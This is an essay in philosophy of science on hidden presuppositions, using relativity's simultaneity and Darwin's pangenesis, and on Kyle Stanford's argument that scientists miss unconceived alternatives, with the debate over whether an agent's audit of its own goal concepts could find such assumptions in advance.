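# Unconceived alternatives and the limits of finding hidden presuppositions in advance

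## What a hidden presupposition is, and what finding one in advance would mean

Physicists before 1905 took it for granted that two events either happen at the same time or do not, whoever is watching. But according to Albert Einstein's special theory of relativity, observers who move relative to one another can disagree about which distant events are simultaneous, and none of them is mistaken. Most people who used the phrase "at the same time" had never noticed that they were assuming otherwise. In his autobiographical notes, Einstein described the assumption as an axiom "anchored in the unconscious".

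Could anyone have found that assumption by examining the concept, before a rival theory exposed it? A rival theory is a worked-out account of the same phenomena that denies something the accepted theory takes for granted. The answer matters to philosophers of science because Kyle Stanford argues that scientists regularly miss serious alternatives to the theories they accept. It also matters to any agent, human or artificial, that wants to check the concepts it uses to state its own goals, since if one of those concepts fails, the agent may no longer be able to work out what the goal requires.

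### Presupposition and its failure

Philosophers of language call an assumption of this kind a presupposition. The idea goes back to Gottlob Frege in the 1890s, but the standard example is a sentence that Bertrand Russell and P. F. Strawson later disagreed about, "The king of France is bald", uttered when France has no king. Russell held that the sentence is false because it entails that there is a king of France. Strawson replied in 1950 that a speaker who utters it presupposes a king but does not assert that there is one, so the utterance is neither true nor false (Cohen 2008, *Strawson*, lecture notes).

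On the usual formal definition, which follows Strawson, sentence A presupposes sentence B if and only if B is true whenever A is either true or false. We can therefore test for a presupposition by denying A and seeing whether B still follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) describes this test and its exceptions. "The king of France is not bald" presupposes that France has a king just as much as "The king of France is bald" does. So, normally, do "Is the king of France bald?" and "Perhaps the king of France is bald". This means that someone who tests a statement by asking whether it is true and collecting evidence on either side can leave its presupposition unquestioned throughout.

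*Incommensurability Explained in the Terms of Presuppositions* (Grobler 2023) gives an everyday example of a failed presupposition. If Mary has never smoked, neither "yes" nor "no" is a true answer to the question "Has Mary quit smoking?" The right reply is that she never smoked, which Grobler calls a corrective answer, meaning one that denies the presupposition. He gives the same analysis of the question of how fast the Earth moves through the ether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. On his account, experimenters should have withdrawn the question instead of looking for a number.

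Strawson defines presupposition as a relation between sentences, which leaves it unclear from whom a presupposition could be hidden. In *Presuppositions*, Robert Stalnaker (1973) treats it instead as something people do. Roughly, a speaker presupposes something when he is disposed to talk as if he takes its truth for granted and assumes that his audience can tell. Stalnaker adds that people do this "often unconsciously". In his example, from the 1972 American election, one person asks who will win and another answers "George McGovern". Both presuppose that Richard Nixon will be a candidate, though neither the question nor the answer requires it. The presupposition would show only in what they were ready to say next, such as "so Nixon will lose".

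Stalnaker also represented a speaker's presuppositions mathematically, as the set of all possible states of the world in which everything the speaker presupposes is true. These are the alternatives that a conversation or inquiry can distinguish among. Inquirers narrow the set as they learn more, but they never consider possibilities outside it. Stalnaker (1970), in *Pragmatics*, allows that a group, an institution or "perhaps a machine" can have presuppositions too.

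The two approaches still disagree about what happens to a statement's truth value when its presupposition fails. On Strawson's theory, the statement is then neither true nor false. Cohen regards these gaps as the theory's main weakness, and Stalnaker doubts that anyone has clear intuitions about them. An account of hidden presuppositions doesn't need to settle this and can use a broader definition, on which a presupposition is something that must hold for a statement or concept to apply as its users intend. It is hidden if they rely on it without having stated or questioned it.

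Some presupposition failures are more serious than others. Stalnaker imagines two people debating whether to vote for Daniels or O'Leary, on the false presupposition that these are the candidates. They have wasted their time if they wanted to decide how to vote, but the mistake hardly matters if they wanted to compare the two men's characters. Stephen Yablo's *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure* defines the milder sort as one in which a sentence presupposes a falsehood but still makes a claim that we can judge true or false.

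### Puddles and phlogiston

Some concepts presuppose very little. "Puddle" mostly describes a small pool of liquid on the ground. A person can use the word with no theory of water at all, and it still applied after chemists stopped regarding water as an element and began to regard it as a compound. Eighteenth-century chemists used "phlogiston", by contrast, for a substance that burning bodies were supposed to give off, so the word applies to something only if that theory of burning is right, at least in outline. Chemists later concluded that burning bodies combine with oxygen, which left nothing for "phlogiston" to name.

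Most interesting concepts lie somewhere between these two, and it can be hard to tell where. Grobler, following the Polish philosopher Ryszard Wójcicki, mentions Aristotle's claim that heavy bodies fall down. Aristotle wrongly took "down" to be a direction built into the world, but he did know something about heavy bodies, and people still use the word. "At the same time" is similar. It seems as free of hidden presuppositions as "puddle", and for two clocks in one room it nearly is.

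The presupposition that fails may be about a predicate's arity (the number of items it relates) rather than about whether something exists. Grobler argues that scientists have presuppositions of both kinds, and his example of the first is "mass". In classical mechanics, mass belongs to a body by itself, whereas relativistic mass is a relation between a body and a frame of reference (a standpoint, in some state of motion, from which an observer assigns times and places). He concludes that most classical laws are, strictly, neither true nor false. The example is open to dispute, because some physicists use "mass" only for rest mass, on which all observers agree. "At the same time" is a clearer example. People took it to relate two events, but according to relativity, it relates two events and a frame of reference when the events are at a distance from each other.

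That kind of mistake is probably harder to spot than believing in phlogiston, because a sentence that is missing a third term still seems complete. A chemist who uses the word "phlogiston" at least knows he is talking about a substance, and can wonder whether it exists.

### Noticing, stating and doubting

"Finding" a presupposition can mean three different things, and much of the disagreement about whether it is possible in advance comes from not distinguishing them.

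Someone may notice that a concept assumes something without being able to say what. A physicist might feel, for example, that "at the same time" takes something about observers for granted. Stating the assumption exactly is a further achievement. In this case, the assumption is that whether two distant events are simultaneous does not depend on the motion of whoever is judging. Having reason to think the assumption false is a separate achievement, because an inquirer can state a presupposition precisely, examine it closely, and find no grounds for doubt.

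In Mary's case the three take almost no effort. Anyone who understands the question can say what it presupposes, and asking Mary's sister will settle whether it is true. The three are easier to tell apart in another of Grobler's examples, a much-discussed one that he takes from the literature on knowledge. A visitor to a zoo sees a striped animal behind a sign that reads "zebra" and believes that it is a zebra. She takes for granted that the zoo has not painted a mule, though she may never have thought about this. If a philosopher points it out, she will have noticed the presupposition and can state it, but she will have no reason to doubt it until somebody reports a zebra loose in the neighbourhood.

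Einstein's remark about simultaneity blurs the distinction between these achievements. He thought that clearly recognising the axiom and its "arbitrary character" already amounted to having the solution. But seeing that an axiom is arbitrary means seeing that nothing compels anyone to accept it. This goes beyond noticing the axiom, but it isn't evidence against it, since many assumptions that look arbitrary turn out to be true.

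### The argument in steps

The worry that a search for presuppositions must miss the important ones can be set out like this:

1. Scientists often accept a theory by eliminative inference: they rule out all the competitors they have considered and accept the theory that remains.
2. In doing so they have repeatedly overlooked an unconceived alternative, that is, a serious rival theory that fits the evidence of the day about as well as the accepted one and that nobody has yet thought of.
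3. They are therefore probably overlooking some now. (This inference from past failures to present ones is Stanford's "new induction".)
4. A rival theory denies something that the accepted theory takes for granted. So wherever there is an unconceived alternative, the accepted theory has a presupposition that the alternative would deny.
5. Until somebody conceives the alternative, nobody can recognise that presupposition as a presupposition.
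6. An agent states its goals in goal concepts, such as "person" or "at the same time". It draws these from its ontology, the kinds of things, properties and relations in terms of which it models the world. The presuppositions of its theories therefore pass into its goals.
7. The presuppositions whose failure would upset those goals most are ones that only an unconceived alternative would deny.
8. So an agent that carries out an audit, a deliberate search for the presuppositions of its own concepts, cannot find in advance the commitments that matter most.

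Step 5 moves from missing theories to invisible presuppositions. The earlier steps concern theories that nobody has worked out, and working out a theory is a large job that takes equations or mechanisms and some account of the evidence the old theory already explained. Noticing an assumption seems much easier. The zoo visitor can see that she is relying on the zoo's honesty without being able to say where else a striped animal might have come from. Perhaps the deep assumptions of physics are different, because an assumption that nobody has ever imagined to be false does not look like an assumption and is taken as part of a word's meaning. Either way, step 5 does not follow from step 4 and needs its own support.

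Steps 6 and 7 rely on further premises. Stanford's argument is about communities of scientists and their theories, and extending it to one agent and its goals requires more argument. For example, it is not obvious that "person" depends on fundamental physics in the way that "at the same time" does. Step 7 also assumes that the failures nobody can foresee are the harmful ones, but some may be as harmless as the mistake about Daniels and O'Leary was when only their characters were in question.

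### Three strengths of the claim

Step 5 as written is very strong. It helps to separate it from two weaker claims that people could fall back on.

The strict claim is that nobody can recognise a presupposition as one before a rival theory exists. A single good case would refute it, namely a dated text in which somebody states a presupposition of the accepted theory, and treats it as open to question, when no worked-out rival was available. The rival has to be "worked-out" because questioning anything means entertaining its denial. If the bare thought "perhaps simultaneity depends on the observer" counted as a rival theory, the strict claim could never fail. It is harder to say how precise the early statement must be, but a vague unease about "time" should probably not count. Einstein seems to have thought that analysis could make progress without a rival. In a 1916 passage quoted in the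 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Einstein's Philosophy of Science*, he says that inquirers may remove, correct or replace a concept under scrutiny, and he mentions a new system only for replacement. But this is an opinion about method, and refuting the strict claim requires an actual case.

The more modest ranking claim is that, before a rival exists, an audit may list presuppositions but cannot identify which will fail. One correct guess would be weak evidence against this, because a person who doubts forty assumptions will be right about some of them, and historians remember the successes. Stronger evidence would show that inquirers did better than chance at picking out the presuppositions that later failed, for reasons they could give at the time, and would include a count of the suspicions that came to nothing. A defender of the ranking claim might cite Grobler's account of Mercury.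 The point at which Mercury comes closest to the sun shifts in a way that Newtonian gravitation could not explain. Physicists knew this, but on Grobler's account they were readier to drop the puzzle than the theory, until general relativity overturned one of the theory's presuppositions. They had evidence of a problem for a long time without knowing its source. If the ranking claim is right, the conclusion in step 8 becomes that the agent may well have listed the presupposition that will fail, among many that never will, but cannot tell which it is.

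The last claim, the completeness claim, is that no inquirer can know that its list of presuppositions is complete. History is of little use in refuting it, because a list that nothing has yet upset may be complete without anyone knowing it. A refutation would need a domain in which an inquirer could prove that nothing had been left out, by an argument that did not itself rest on an unexamined assumption. The obvious place to look is a small formal system whose rules are fully specified. Natural language is less promising. Linguists have catalogued many words and constructions that carry presuppositions ("stop", "know", "the"), but the encyclopedia entry on presupposition points out that its own authors presupposed that their readers would understand English. Even a perfect catalogue would have missed that presupposition, because it has nothing to do with the meaning of any word they used.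 An agent for which only the completeness claim held could still find many of its commitments, and even rank them sensibly, but it could not know that it had found them all.

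## Stanford's argument that scientists miss serious alternatives

The first three steps of that argument come from the American philosopher of science Kyle Stanford, mainly his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*. Stanford was arguing against scientific realism, roughly the view that the central claims of our best theories are probably or approximately true, including claims about things too small or too distant to observe. His argument is about theories and the people who devise them, so it has to succeed for them before anyone can extend it to concepts.

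### Eliminative inference and its weak point

A detective knows that one of five suspects in a secluded manor committed a murder. The evidence clears four of them, so she concludes that the fifth is guilty. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, uses a case like this to illustrate eliminative inference, which has this general form:

- H₁ or H₂ or … or Hₙ
- not H₁, not H₂, …, not Hₙ₋₁
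- therefore Hₙ

The logic is fine, though on the second line scientists can usually claim only that the other hypotheses are very improbable. The problem is the first line, because the inference reaches the truth only if the true hypothesis is on the list. If the culprit was a sixth person hiding in the attic, the detective can be right to clear the four suspects and still arrest the wrong person.

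No reasoner can check this by comparing the list with the truth. Stanford therefore requires that the reasoner have good reason to think, before eliminating anything, that the list includes all the likely or plausible alternatives. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, quotes this condition and Stanford's view that scientists often, perhaps typically, reason by elimination. The detective may well meet the condition, since only a limited number of people can be in a manor, and Stanford doesn't object to elimination in cases like hers. But he doubts that anyone meets it when asking what matter consists of or how heredity works.

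Others worried before Stanford that scientists might miss alternatives. John Stuart Mill wrote in the nineteenth century that two conflicting hypotheses sometimes account for all the known phenomena, and that there are probably a thousand more that "our minds are unfitted to conceive". The French physicist Pierre Duhem made the point with an experiment on light. According to one theory, light is a stream of fast particles and should travel faster in water than in air. According to its rival, light is a wave in a medium and should travel faster in air. Léon Foucault built an apparatus to compare the speeds and found that light travels faster in air.

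Duhem thought that Foucault's experiment did not even refute the particle theory, because it tested that theory together with many other assumptions about how light particles behave in water, and any of those might have been wrong. He added that even if the particle theory were refuted, the wave theory would not follow. When two theorems of geometry contradict each other, one of them must be true, but physicists cannot count on a "strict dilemma" of this kind, since light might be something else altogether. Within a generation, physicists had quantum theory, on which light is neither a swarm of projectiles nor a vibration in a medium.

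Later philosophers distinguished different ways that evidence can fail to settle a question. Stanford's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, begins with a shopper who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. She may have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. We can't work out which from the total, but we could by looking in her bag. Lawrence Sklar calls the scientific version transient underdetermination, in which two theories make different predictions somewhere but the current evidence supports them about equally.

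Other philosophers have preferred to look for permanent cases, in which no possible evidence could decide between two theories. For example, Newton's mechanics makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or drifting at a constant speed. Stanford thinks these cases do little damage. A Newtonian can decline to say how fast the universe is drifting. The possibility that a powerful demon is faking all our evidence threatens every belief equally, so it is not a special problem for science. Stanford thinks transient underdetermination is a real problem if it is also recurrent, so that whenever scientists have to decide whether to believe a theory, at least one equally well-supported rival exists.

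Sklar took for granted that there are many respectable hypotheses nobody has thought of yet. Realists reply, as Philip Kitcher did, that they will start worrying when somebody shows them one. Stanford cannot do this, because an alternative he could describe would no longer be unconceived. He also agrees with realists that the mere possibility of such alternatives is no reason for doubt. So he needs indirect evidence that they exist, and he looks for it in the history of science.

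### The new induction

Magnus reconstructs Stanford's new induction roughly as follows:

1. Past scientists typically failed to conceive of alternatives to their favourite theories, which were successful at the time.
2. So present scientists fail to conceive of alternatives to their own favourite theories.
3. So we should not believe the best present theories, insofar as scientists reached them by eliminative inference.

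A past case supports the first premise only if the later theory was an unconceived alternative in the full sense, not just a replacement for the earlier one. Stanford counts such an alternative as serious if a scientific community later accepted it. He claims to find this pattern in nearly every field. In mechanics, he argues, the evidence for Aristotle's theory also supported Descartes's, the evidence for Descartes's also supported Newton's, and the evidence for Newton's also supported the theories that physicists hold today.

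The inference from past scientists to present ones is an ordinary induction, but there are also reasons to expect scientists to miss alternatives. Stanford suggests that people are bad at exhausting a range of possibilities that has no clear limits. Magnus adds a reason from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of scientific revolutions. Scientists make progress by sharing a framework and not questioning all of it at once, and they would get very little done if they waited for someone to survey every possibility. If that is right, overlooking alternatives is a by-product of good scientific practice rather than a lapse.

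It is less clear how much of science the conclusion covers. Stanford says that his scepticism is limited, but he also applies it to "virtually all" fundamental theories about remote parts of nature, which for him include the Earth's distant past and the smallest workings of the body. Magnus argues that Stanford is entitled only to the limited version. For example, Stanford's list of doubtful beliefs includes the claim that gravity bends the light of distant stars. Astronomers have observed this bending near the sun during eclipses. Because the sun is a typical star, they can infer that the result extends to other stars without eliminating a list of rival theories.

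The older argument that Stanford had in mind is the pessimistic induction, which holds that many once-successful theories turned out to be false, so today's successful theories probably will too. Its defenders usually cite a list that Larry Laudan published in 1981, which includes the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, phlogiston, the caloric fluid that was supposed to be heat, and the ether. Stanford generalises from past theorists' failures to think of alternatives rather than from the falsity of their theories, and he concludes that theorists today are in the same position. Even if today's theories are much better than the old ones, today's theorists may be no better at imagining alternatives.

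### Three theories of heredity

Most of Stanford's historical evidence comes from about 25 years in the nineteenth century, when Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann each tried to explain heredity. He chose biology because he expected unconceived alternatives to be harder to find there than in theoretical physics. He also wanted a period recent enough that its scientists shared basic assumptions with modern biologists, such as the rejection of a special life force.

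Darwin published pangenesis, his theory of heredity, in 1868, though he had first formulated it in the 1840s, according to *The Darwin of pangenesis* (2010). He proposed that every cell of the body throws off tiny particles called gemmules, which circulate, multiply by dividing, and collect in the reproductive cells. In the offspring, they direct the growth of parts like the ones they came from. On this theory, children resemble their parents because they receive their gemmules, an animal can regrow a limb because gemmules gather where the old one was, and a child can resemble a great-grandparent because gemmules can lie dormant for generations. The theory also explained the inheritance of acquired characteristics, which Darwin firmly believed in, because changes to a parent's body during life also change its gemmules.

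Darwin called pangenesis a "provisional hypothesis" in public but was much more confident in private. In February 1868 he told the botanist Joseph Hooker that if the theory was "now stillborn", it would surely reappear one day with another father and another name.

According to Stanford, Darwin missed the possibility that parent and child resemble each other because of a common cause. Low air pressure, for example, causes both a barometer's fall and the storm that follows, without the fall causing the storm. If a mother and daughter both have brown eyes, then on Darwin's theory the mother's eyes shed the gemmules that shape her daughter's eyes, so the mother's eyes are a cause of the daughter's. On a common-cause theory, both pairs of eyes develop from hereditary material that the two women share, and the mother's eyes contribute nothing to her daughter's. Modern genetics is a theory of this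 type.

The common-cause theory counts as an unconceived alternative only if it never occurred to Darwin, not if he considered and rejected it. This is difficult to prove, and Stanford relies mostly on Darwin's silence. Sample (2015), in *Stanford’s Unconceived Alternatives from the Perspective of Epistemic Obligations*, quotes Stanford's finding that Darwin showed "no evidence of having considered and rejected the idea of a common cause". The silence is informative because, on Stanford's account, a common cause would have explained the central phenomena of heredity just as well, and an author as careful as Darwin would presumably have mentioned such an obvious competitor if he had seen it.

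Stanford's other evidence is Darwin's reaction when his cousin Galton showed him a theory of this kind in 1875. Galton used the word "stirp" for all the hereditary germs in the newly fertilised egg, which he wrote receives nothing from its parents after that except nourishment. Darwin's reply of 7 November, which Pearson prints in full in *Life of Francis Galton*, shows that he was baffled. He could not "fully grasp" where the two of them differed, and against one passage he wrote "Awfully difficult to understand". He also could not work out where a male animal's innumerable gemmules came from on Galton's theory.

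The letter is weaker evidence than it first appears. Darwin partly blamed his own muddle-headedness, but he also blamed Galton for a string of undefined terms, and people can fail to follow a badly written paper even if they know the idea in it. A naturalist who spent more than five years on unsuccessful experiments connected with pangenesis later wrote that Darwin did have the rival idea in mind as a logical possibility and was anxious to disprove it by experiment. This recollection dates from after the idea had become famous under Weismann's name, and hindsight tends to distort such recollections. But if it is accurate, then in Stanford's best-known example Darwin had thought of the alternative hypothesis and underrated it.

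Darwin may even have had grounds for underrating it. One of the things he most wanted to explain was the inheritance of acquired characteristics, which is harder to explain if parents' bodies contribute nothing to heredity. We now think his evidence for such inheritance was bad, but given the evidence he accepted, the two theories may not have been equally well supported.

Galton had thought of what Darwin missed, but on Stanford's account he overlooked two other possibilities. He assumed that each unit of hereditary material expresses itself automatically, and did not consider that its expression might depend on its relations to other units. He also assumed that the hereditary material itself develops into the organs, and did not consider that it might encode an organ without turning into one. Weismann overlooked a different possibility, that a skin cell and a nerve cell might each hold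 a full, identical copy of the hereditary material. He thought cells become different from one another because they receive different parts of it.

### Whether realists already had an answer

Anjan Chakravartty argues that none of this gives realists anything new to worry about. In *What you don’t know can’t hurt you* (2007), he readily grants that scientists fail to conceive of promising alternatives, and says this should surprise no one who has been paying attention. But he calls the new induction "something of a novel red herring", because realists already had to explain how they could trust current theories when so many earlier ones had turned out to be false. If they have a good explanation, he thinks it will also answer Stanford's argument.

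Magnus answers that some good replies to the pessimistic induction don't work against Stanford's. A realist might point to the many important discoveries that nobody has overturned. This helps against an induction over theories, but to answer Stanford she would need a list of fields in which scientists have never come up with a new possibility. Or she might argue, as Peter Lipton did, that theories improve by something like natural selection, so we should expect a long record of discarded theories if the surviving ones are good. But selection can only work on theories that somebody has proposed. Magnus also thinks that the failure to consider alternatives explains why so many past theories were false, whereas the pessimistic induction only records that they were.

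Magnus seems to be right about this. A theory's success is evidence about the theory, but it provides very little evidence about how widely its supporters searched before settling on it.

Chakravartty answers both inductions by limiting what realists must believe to the parts of a successful theory that are well supported and likely to survive. Stanford had already considered this strategy and called it a Pyrrhic victory. If realists give up enough to be safe, they can no longer trust theories on the matters they cared about. They also tend to identify the good parts by hindsight, crediting an old theory's success to whatever later scientists kept. Stanford demands a criterion that scientists could apply in advance.

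Chakravartty argues that we should believe in the properties that experimenters can manipulate in detailed and systematic ways. Physicists of different generations held very different theories of the electron, and it is hard to say whether they all believed in the same particle. But they all believed that it has negative charge, and they could use that charge to make things happen. In optics, Augustin Fresnel thought that light travels through an ether. Physicists later gave up the ether but kept his equations for the intensity of reflected and refracted light. Chakravartty argues that it was reasonable to believe those equations even at the time, because they describe properties that experimenters could control. Nobody could manipulate gemmules in this way. He concludes that a careful realist would never have been strongly committed to Stanford's three examples.

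This is a reasonable defence of realism, but it depends on conceding a good deal. Believing in the charge and the equations doesn't settle what kind of thing has the charge or what the equations are about.

### Lone theorists and communities

Darwin, Galton and Weismann were only three scientists, and Ruhmkorff reports an objection from Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith that Stanford has attributed the failings of individuals to science as a whole. The scientific community repaired every omission in his examples fairly quickly, and it now has far more members, who have had far longer to search. Even the Darwin episode contains evidence for this. Pearson records that in March 1876, four months after Darwin's letter expressing bafflement, Alfred Russel Wallace wrote to Galton that Galton's theory was "a decided improvement on Darwin's".

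Stanford meant his claim to apply to groups as well as individual scientists. The abstract of *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Stanford 2006) refers to the repeated failures of "past scientists and scientific communities". His main reply to Forber and Godfrey-Smith is that the range of serious alternatives seems to be indefinite and unbounded. A larger community will explore more of it, but we still can't be confident that any finite search will reach the truth.

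Ruhmkorff points out that this reply needs evidence of its own. If people are bad at detecting tigers, it doesn't follow that there are probably tigers about. Similarly, showing that scientists are bad at noticing unconceived alternatives does not show that there are always more to notice.

In a 2015 rejoinder that Novick and Scholl cite, Stanford took the comparison between past and present scientific communities further. He claimed that modern science has become more conservative, and so may be worse than its predecessors at finding radical alternatives. Scientists now depend on professional careers, peer-reviewed grants and very large projects, all of which make it safer to extend an accepted theory than to spend ten years on a strange one. Darwin had private means and didn't need a committee's approval. Stanford's claim seems plausible, but there are also many more scientists than there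 were in 1868, and they hear about one another's ideas much sooner. The larger number will help much less, though, if the same funding rules lead them all to pursue similar ideas. To tell which effect is larger, we would need to compare discovery rates as well as describe institutions.

In *Presume It Not*, Aaron Novick and Raphael Scholl defend the community in another way. They accept that Darwin believed in pangenesis and overlooked a serious alternative, but point out that his colleagues, including those who accepted natural selection, mostly didn't believe in pangenesis. George Henry Lewes wrote in 1868 that the theory grouped the facts better than any earlier attempt, but complained that "all its elements are inferences". The Italian botanist Federico Delpino listed the unknowns in 1869. Darwin was assuming, without independent evidence, that gemmules exist, have two different kinds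 of affinity, and multiply by division.

Lewes and Delpino were applying the *vera causa* ("true cause") ideal. Scientists who follow it require separate evidence that a proposed cause exists and can produce effects of the relevant kind, even if the cause would explain the facts. Novick and Scholl argue that biologists have broadly kept to this standard ever since, and that it makes them less dependent on eliminative inference.

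Their best example is Calvin Bridges's work on sex chromosomes, published between 1913 and 1916. Occasionally a mother's two X chromosomes fail to separate, so that one egg receives both and another receives neither. Offspring that received both X chromosomes from the mother and none from the father showed all of the mother's sex-linked characteristics and none of the father's. Offspring that received an X only from the father showed the reverse. The exceptional and normal offspring had the same parents but differed in where their X chromosomes came from, so comparing them was in effect a controlled experiment. Biologists found this evidence more persuasive than the chromosome theory's earlier explanatory successes.

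The ideal does not eliminate unconceived alternatives. Oswald Avery and his colleagues reported in 1944 that DNA from one form of a bacterium could transform another form, but critics suspected that traces of protein were responsible. By the mid-1950s the extracts contained at most 0.02 per cent protein and still transformed bacteria. One critic then suggested that the DNA was only protecting the protein that caused the transformation. Novick and Scholl admit that such possibilities remain, but these possibilities concern contaminants and mechanisms, which biologists know how to look for.

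For experimental biology since 1900, this is probably the best reply to Stanford. It helps less where scientists can't isolate a cause and change it. Its equivalent for a concept like "at the same time" is not obvious, since simultaneity is not a substance that scientists can purify.

### What the sample is a sample of

Ruhmkorff thinks that Stanford's induction rests on a biased sample of past cases, because every theory Stanford examines is one that scientists later rejected. Stanford could hardly have done otherwise. He cannot describe unconceived alternatives to current theories, and realists can't cite current theories as cases where no alternative exists, because whether one exists is the point in dispute. As a result, the record could never have contained a case that counted against him. The three theories of heredity also concern the same phenomena and contradict one another, so at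 most one theory in any such series can be true. Ruhmkorff concludes that the effective sample size is one.

He adds that the record fits equally well with a more optimistic hypothesis, that each field has only a few serious theories and that scientists are good at comparing theories but slow to think of them. Each rejected theory would then have given way to one that nobody had previously conceived, as Stanford found. But past failures would be encouraging, because each one would make the remaining theories more likely to be true. Suppose a field has four possible theories, each equally likely to be true, and scientists have refuted three. The fourth theory's chance of being true has risen from 1 in 4 to certainty. If there were 400 theories, refuting three would raise each remaining theory's chance only from 1 in 400 to 1 in 397. How encouraging past failures are therefore depends largely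 on how many theories nobody has thought of. Estimating that number is a separate problem, which probability theorists approach through the catch-all hypothesis that none of the theories considered so far is true.

Ruhmkorff's objection is serious, but he does not claim to have shown that alternatives are few. He says realists still need to give some reason to think that unconceived alternatives to the theories they believe are unlikely to exist. An inquirer who doesn't know whether alternatives are plentiful or scarce is not in a comfortable position.

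Magnus raises a related difficulty about which past alternatives were serious. Suppose somebody had proposed special relativity in 1785. All the objects that physicists had observed moved slowly enough for its effects to be negligible, so the evidence was compatible with it. But by the standards of 1785 it would have looked like a sceptical fantasy, and Magnus thinks physicists would have been entitled to ignore it. Stanford's test counts it as serious because physicists eventually accepted it. Magnus objects that almost anything might be serious by this test. If we all woke up tomorrow outside a computer simulation, we would come to accept that we had been living in one, but that gives us no reason to take the idea seriously today.

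Sample reports that Stanford has two answers to this kind of criticism. First, he chose a narrow period in which scientists shared the same background assumptions, so Galton's theory was serious by Darwin's own standards. Second, even if past scientists missed something because of when they lived, present scientists also live at a particular time and have blind spots of their own. Sample finds the first answer unsatisfying unless Stanford can say what limited Darwin, who may just have had a personal bias that his colleagues did not share. The second answer seems harder to dismiss, because we can know why somebody overlooked a possibility without knowing how to avoid doing the same.

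Recent historical work suggests that Stanford's test may also miss some serious alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2023 work by the historian Gregory Radick as an example of counterfactual history, which asks how science might have developed if events had gone differently. If scientific communities sometimes adopt one good theory rather than another by accident, then some serious alternatives never won acceptance, and a historian who counts only the theories that later scientists accepted will miss them. So the test may count too many alternatives, as Magnus thinks, and also too few. The entry describes the question as unresolved.

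### Unconceived objections

In *Historical Inductions, Unconceived Alternatives, and Unconceived Objections*, Moti Mizrahi argues that Stanford's reasoning undermines itself. He points out that philosophers have typically failed to think of serious objections to their favourite theories, which other philosophers thought of later. For example, Immanuel Kant distinguished statements true by meaning from statements true by fact, and W. V. O. Quine later argued that there is no principled way to draw the line. By an exactly parallel induction, present philosophers are probably missing serious objections too, so we should not believe a philosophical theory insofar as it looks defensible only because nobody has thought of the objections to it. Antirealism, the view that we should not believe our best scientific theories, is itself a philosophical theory, so anyone who accepts Stanford's induction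 should not believe the conclusion he draws from it.

Mizrahi considers the reply that antirealism is a scientific theory because it rests on historical evidence. He answers that Stanford's own induction would then apply to it directly, so we should not believe antirealism whether or not it is a scientific theory.

That dilemma works only if we drop a qualification. In the version that Mizrahi himself quotes from Magnus, the conclusion covers scientific theories only *insofar as* they result from eliminative inference. Stanford's claim about what Darwin and Galton did or didn't write down is historical, and he did not reach it by eliminating theories about some remote part of nature. The philosophical half of the dilemma is more troublesome, but Mizrahi's argument is also philosophy, so it presumably faces unconceived objections too. Perhaps everyone in this debate should be less confident,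 which is close to what Stanford wanted for science.

One of Mizrahi's examples is Plato's theory of Forms, on which large things are large because they share in a single Form of largeness. He lists it with the "third man" objection, which is that this seems to require a further Form, and then another, without end. But as Mizrahi's own references show, the objection appears in Plato's *Parmenides*, so Plato found a serious problem in his own theory without needing somebody else's finished theory.

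### From missed theories to missed presuppositions

Suppose the new induction holds in the limited form Magnus defends. Then in some fields scientists rely on eliminative inference, have no good reason to think their list of alternatives is complete, and are probably overlooking serious rivals. Each of those rivals denies something the accepted theory takes for granted. It takes two further premises to conclude that the accepted theory has a hidden presupposition that an audit could not find.

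An overlooked rival to a theory may deny something on which a particular concept depends, but most concepts that scientists use to state a theory would survive its defeat. When biologists gave up pangenesis, they abandoned "gemmule", as chemists had abandoned "phlogiston", but they kept "parent" and "offspring". The word "inherit" also survived, but with a small correction, as "down" did. We say that a girl inherits her eyes from her mother, much as she might inherit a house. Galton called it a fallacy to reckon inheritance from parent to child in this way, because he thought the true hereditary link connects the germinal elements from which the two developed. If he was right, the ordinary concept presupposed something that a common-cause theory denies. We cannot use an induction over theories to predict which concepts will survive with a correction and which will fail completely.

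Chakravartty mentions Kitcher's distinction between the "working posits" of a theory, which realists can believe in, and its merely "pre-suppositional" parts. Realists who retreat to the working posits leave the presuppositions behind, so someone could accept that retreat and still not know whether her concepts apply to anything as she intends.

The other premise is that people who have not conceived the rival theory cannot recognise the presupposition either. This is the strict claim, and Stanford's evidence doesn't support it. He shows, at best, that Darwin did not produce a common-cause theory of heredity, which leaves open whether Darwin could have written down "I am assuming that the parent's body is the source of the likeness" if asked to list his assumptions.

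Darwin's critics did list some of his assumptions. Delpino published his catalogue of unknowns six years before Galton's theory appeared. He objected that Darwin lacked evidence, which he could do without offering a better theory. But Darwin had stated those assumptions openly, so they were not hidden. In the passages that Novick and Scholl quote, neither Delpino nor Lewes questions whether heredity runs from the parent's body to the child's. That may be because the assumption could not be noticed without a rival theory, or only because nobody was looking for it. Using the new induction against an audit would require cases in which inquirers deliberately searched a concept for its assumptions and still missed the important one until a rival theory appeared.

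## Why a rival theory can reveal what inspection does not

Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher of science, argued that a deliberate search of that kind is bound to miss the deepest assumptions. In his 1975 book *Against Method*, he claims that people cannot discover these assumptions from inside their own way of thinking and need an incompatible theory to compare it with.

### Feyerabend's argument

He starts from an ordinary habit of speech. We say "the table is brown" in good light, and "the table seems to be brown" when the light is poor or we distrust our eyes. In speaking this way, we take it for granted that in familiar circumstances our senses show us the world as it is, that the air between us and the table distorts nothing, and that light carries a true picture. Few people have ever stated these assumptions. We also can't test them simply by looking, because every act of looking relies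 on them. Feyerabend thinks that scientists' observations and techniques rest on similar principles. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every observation report relies on assumptions about the world and about the observer.
2. To test an assumption by observation, we need reports that do not already rely on it.
3. For the most general assumptions there are no such reports, as long as everyone keeps to the same theory.
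4. So the criticism has to come from outside, from a theory that describes the same observations on different assumptions.

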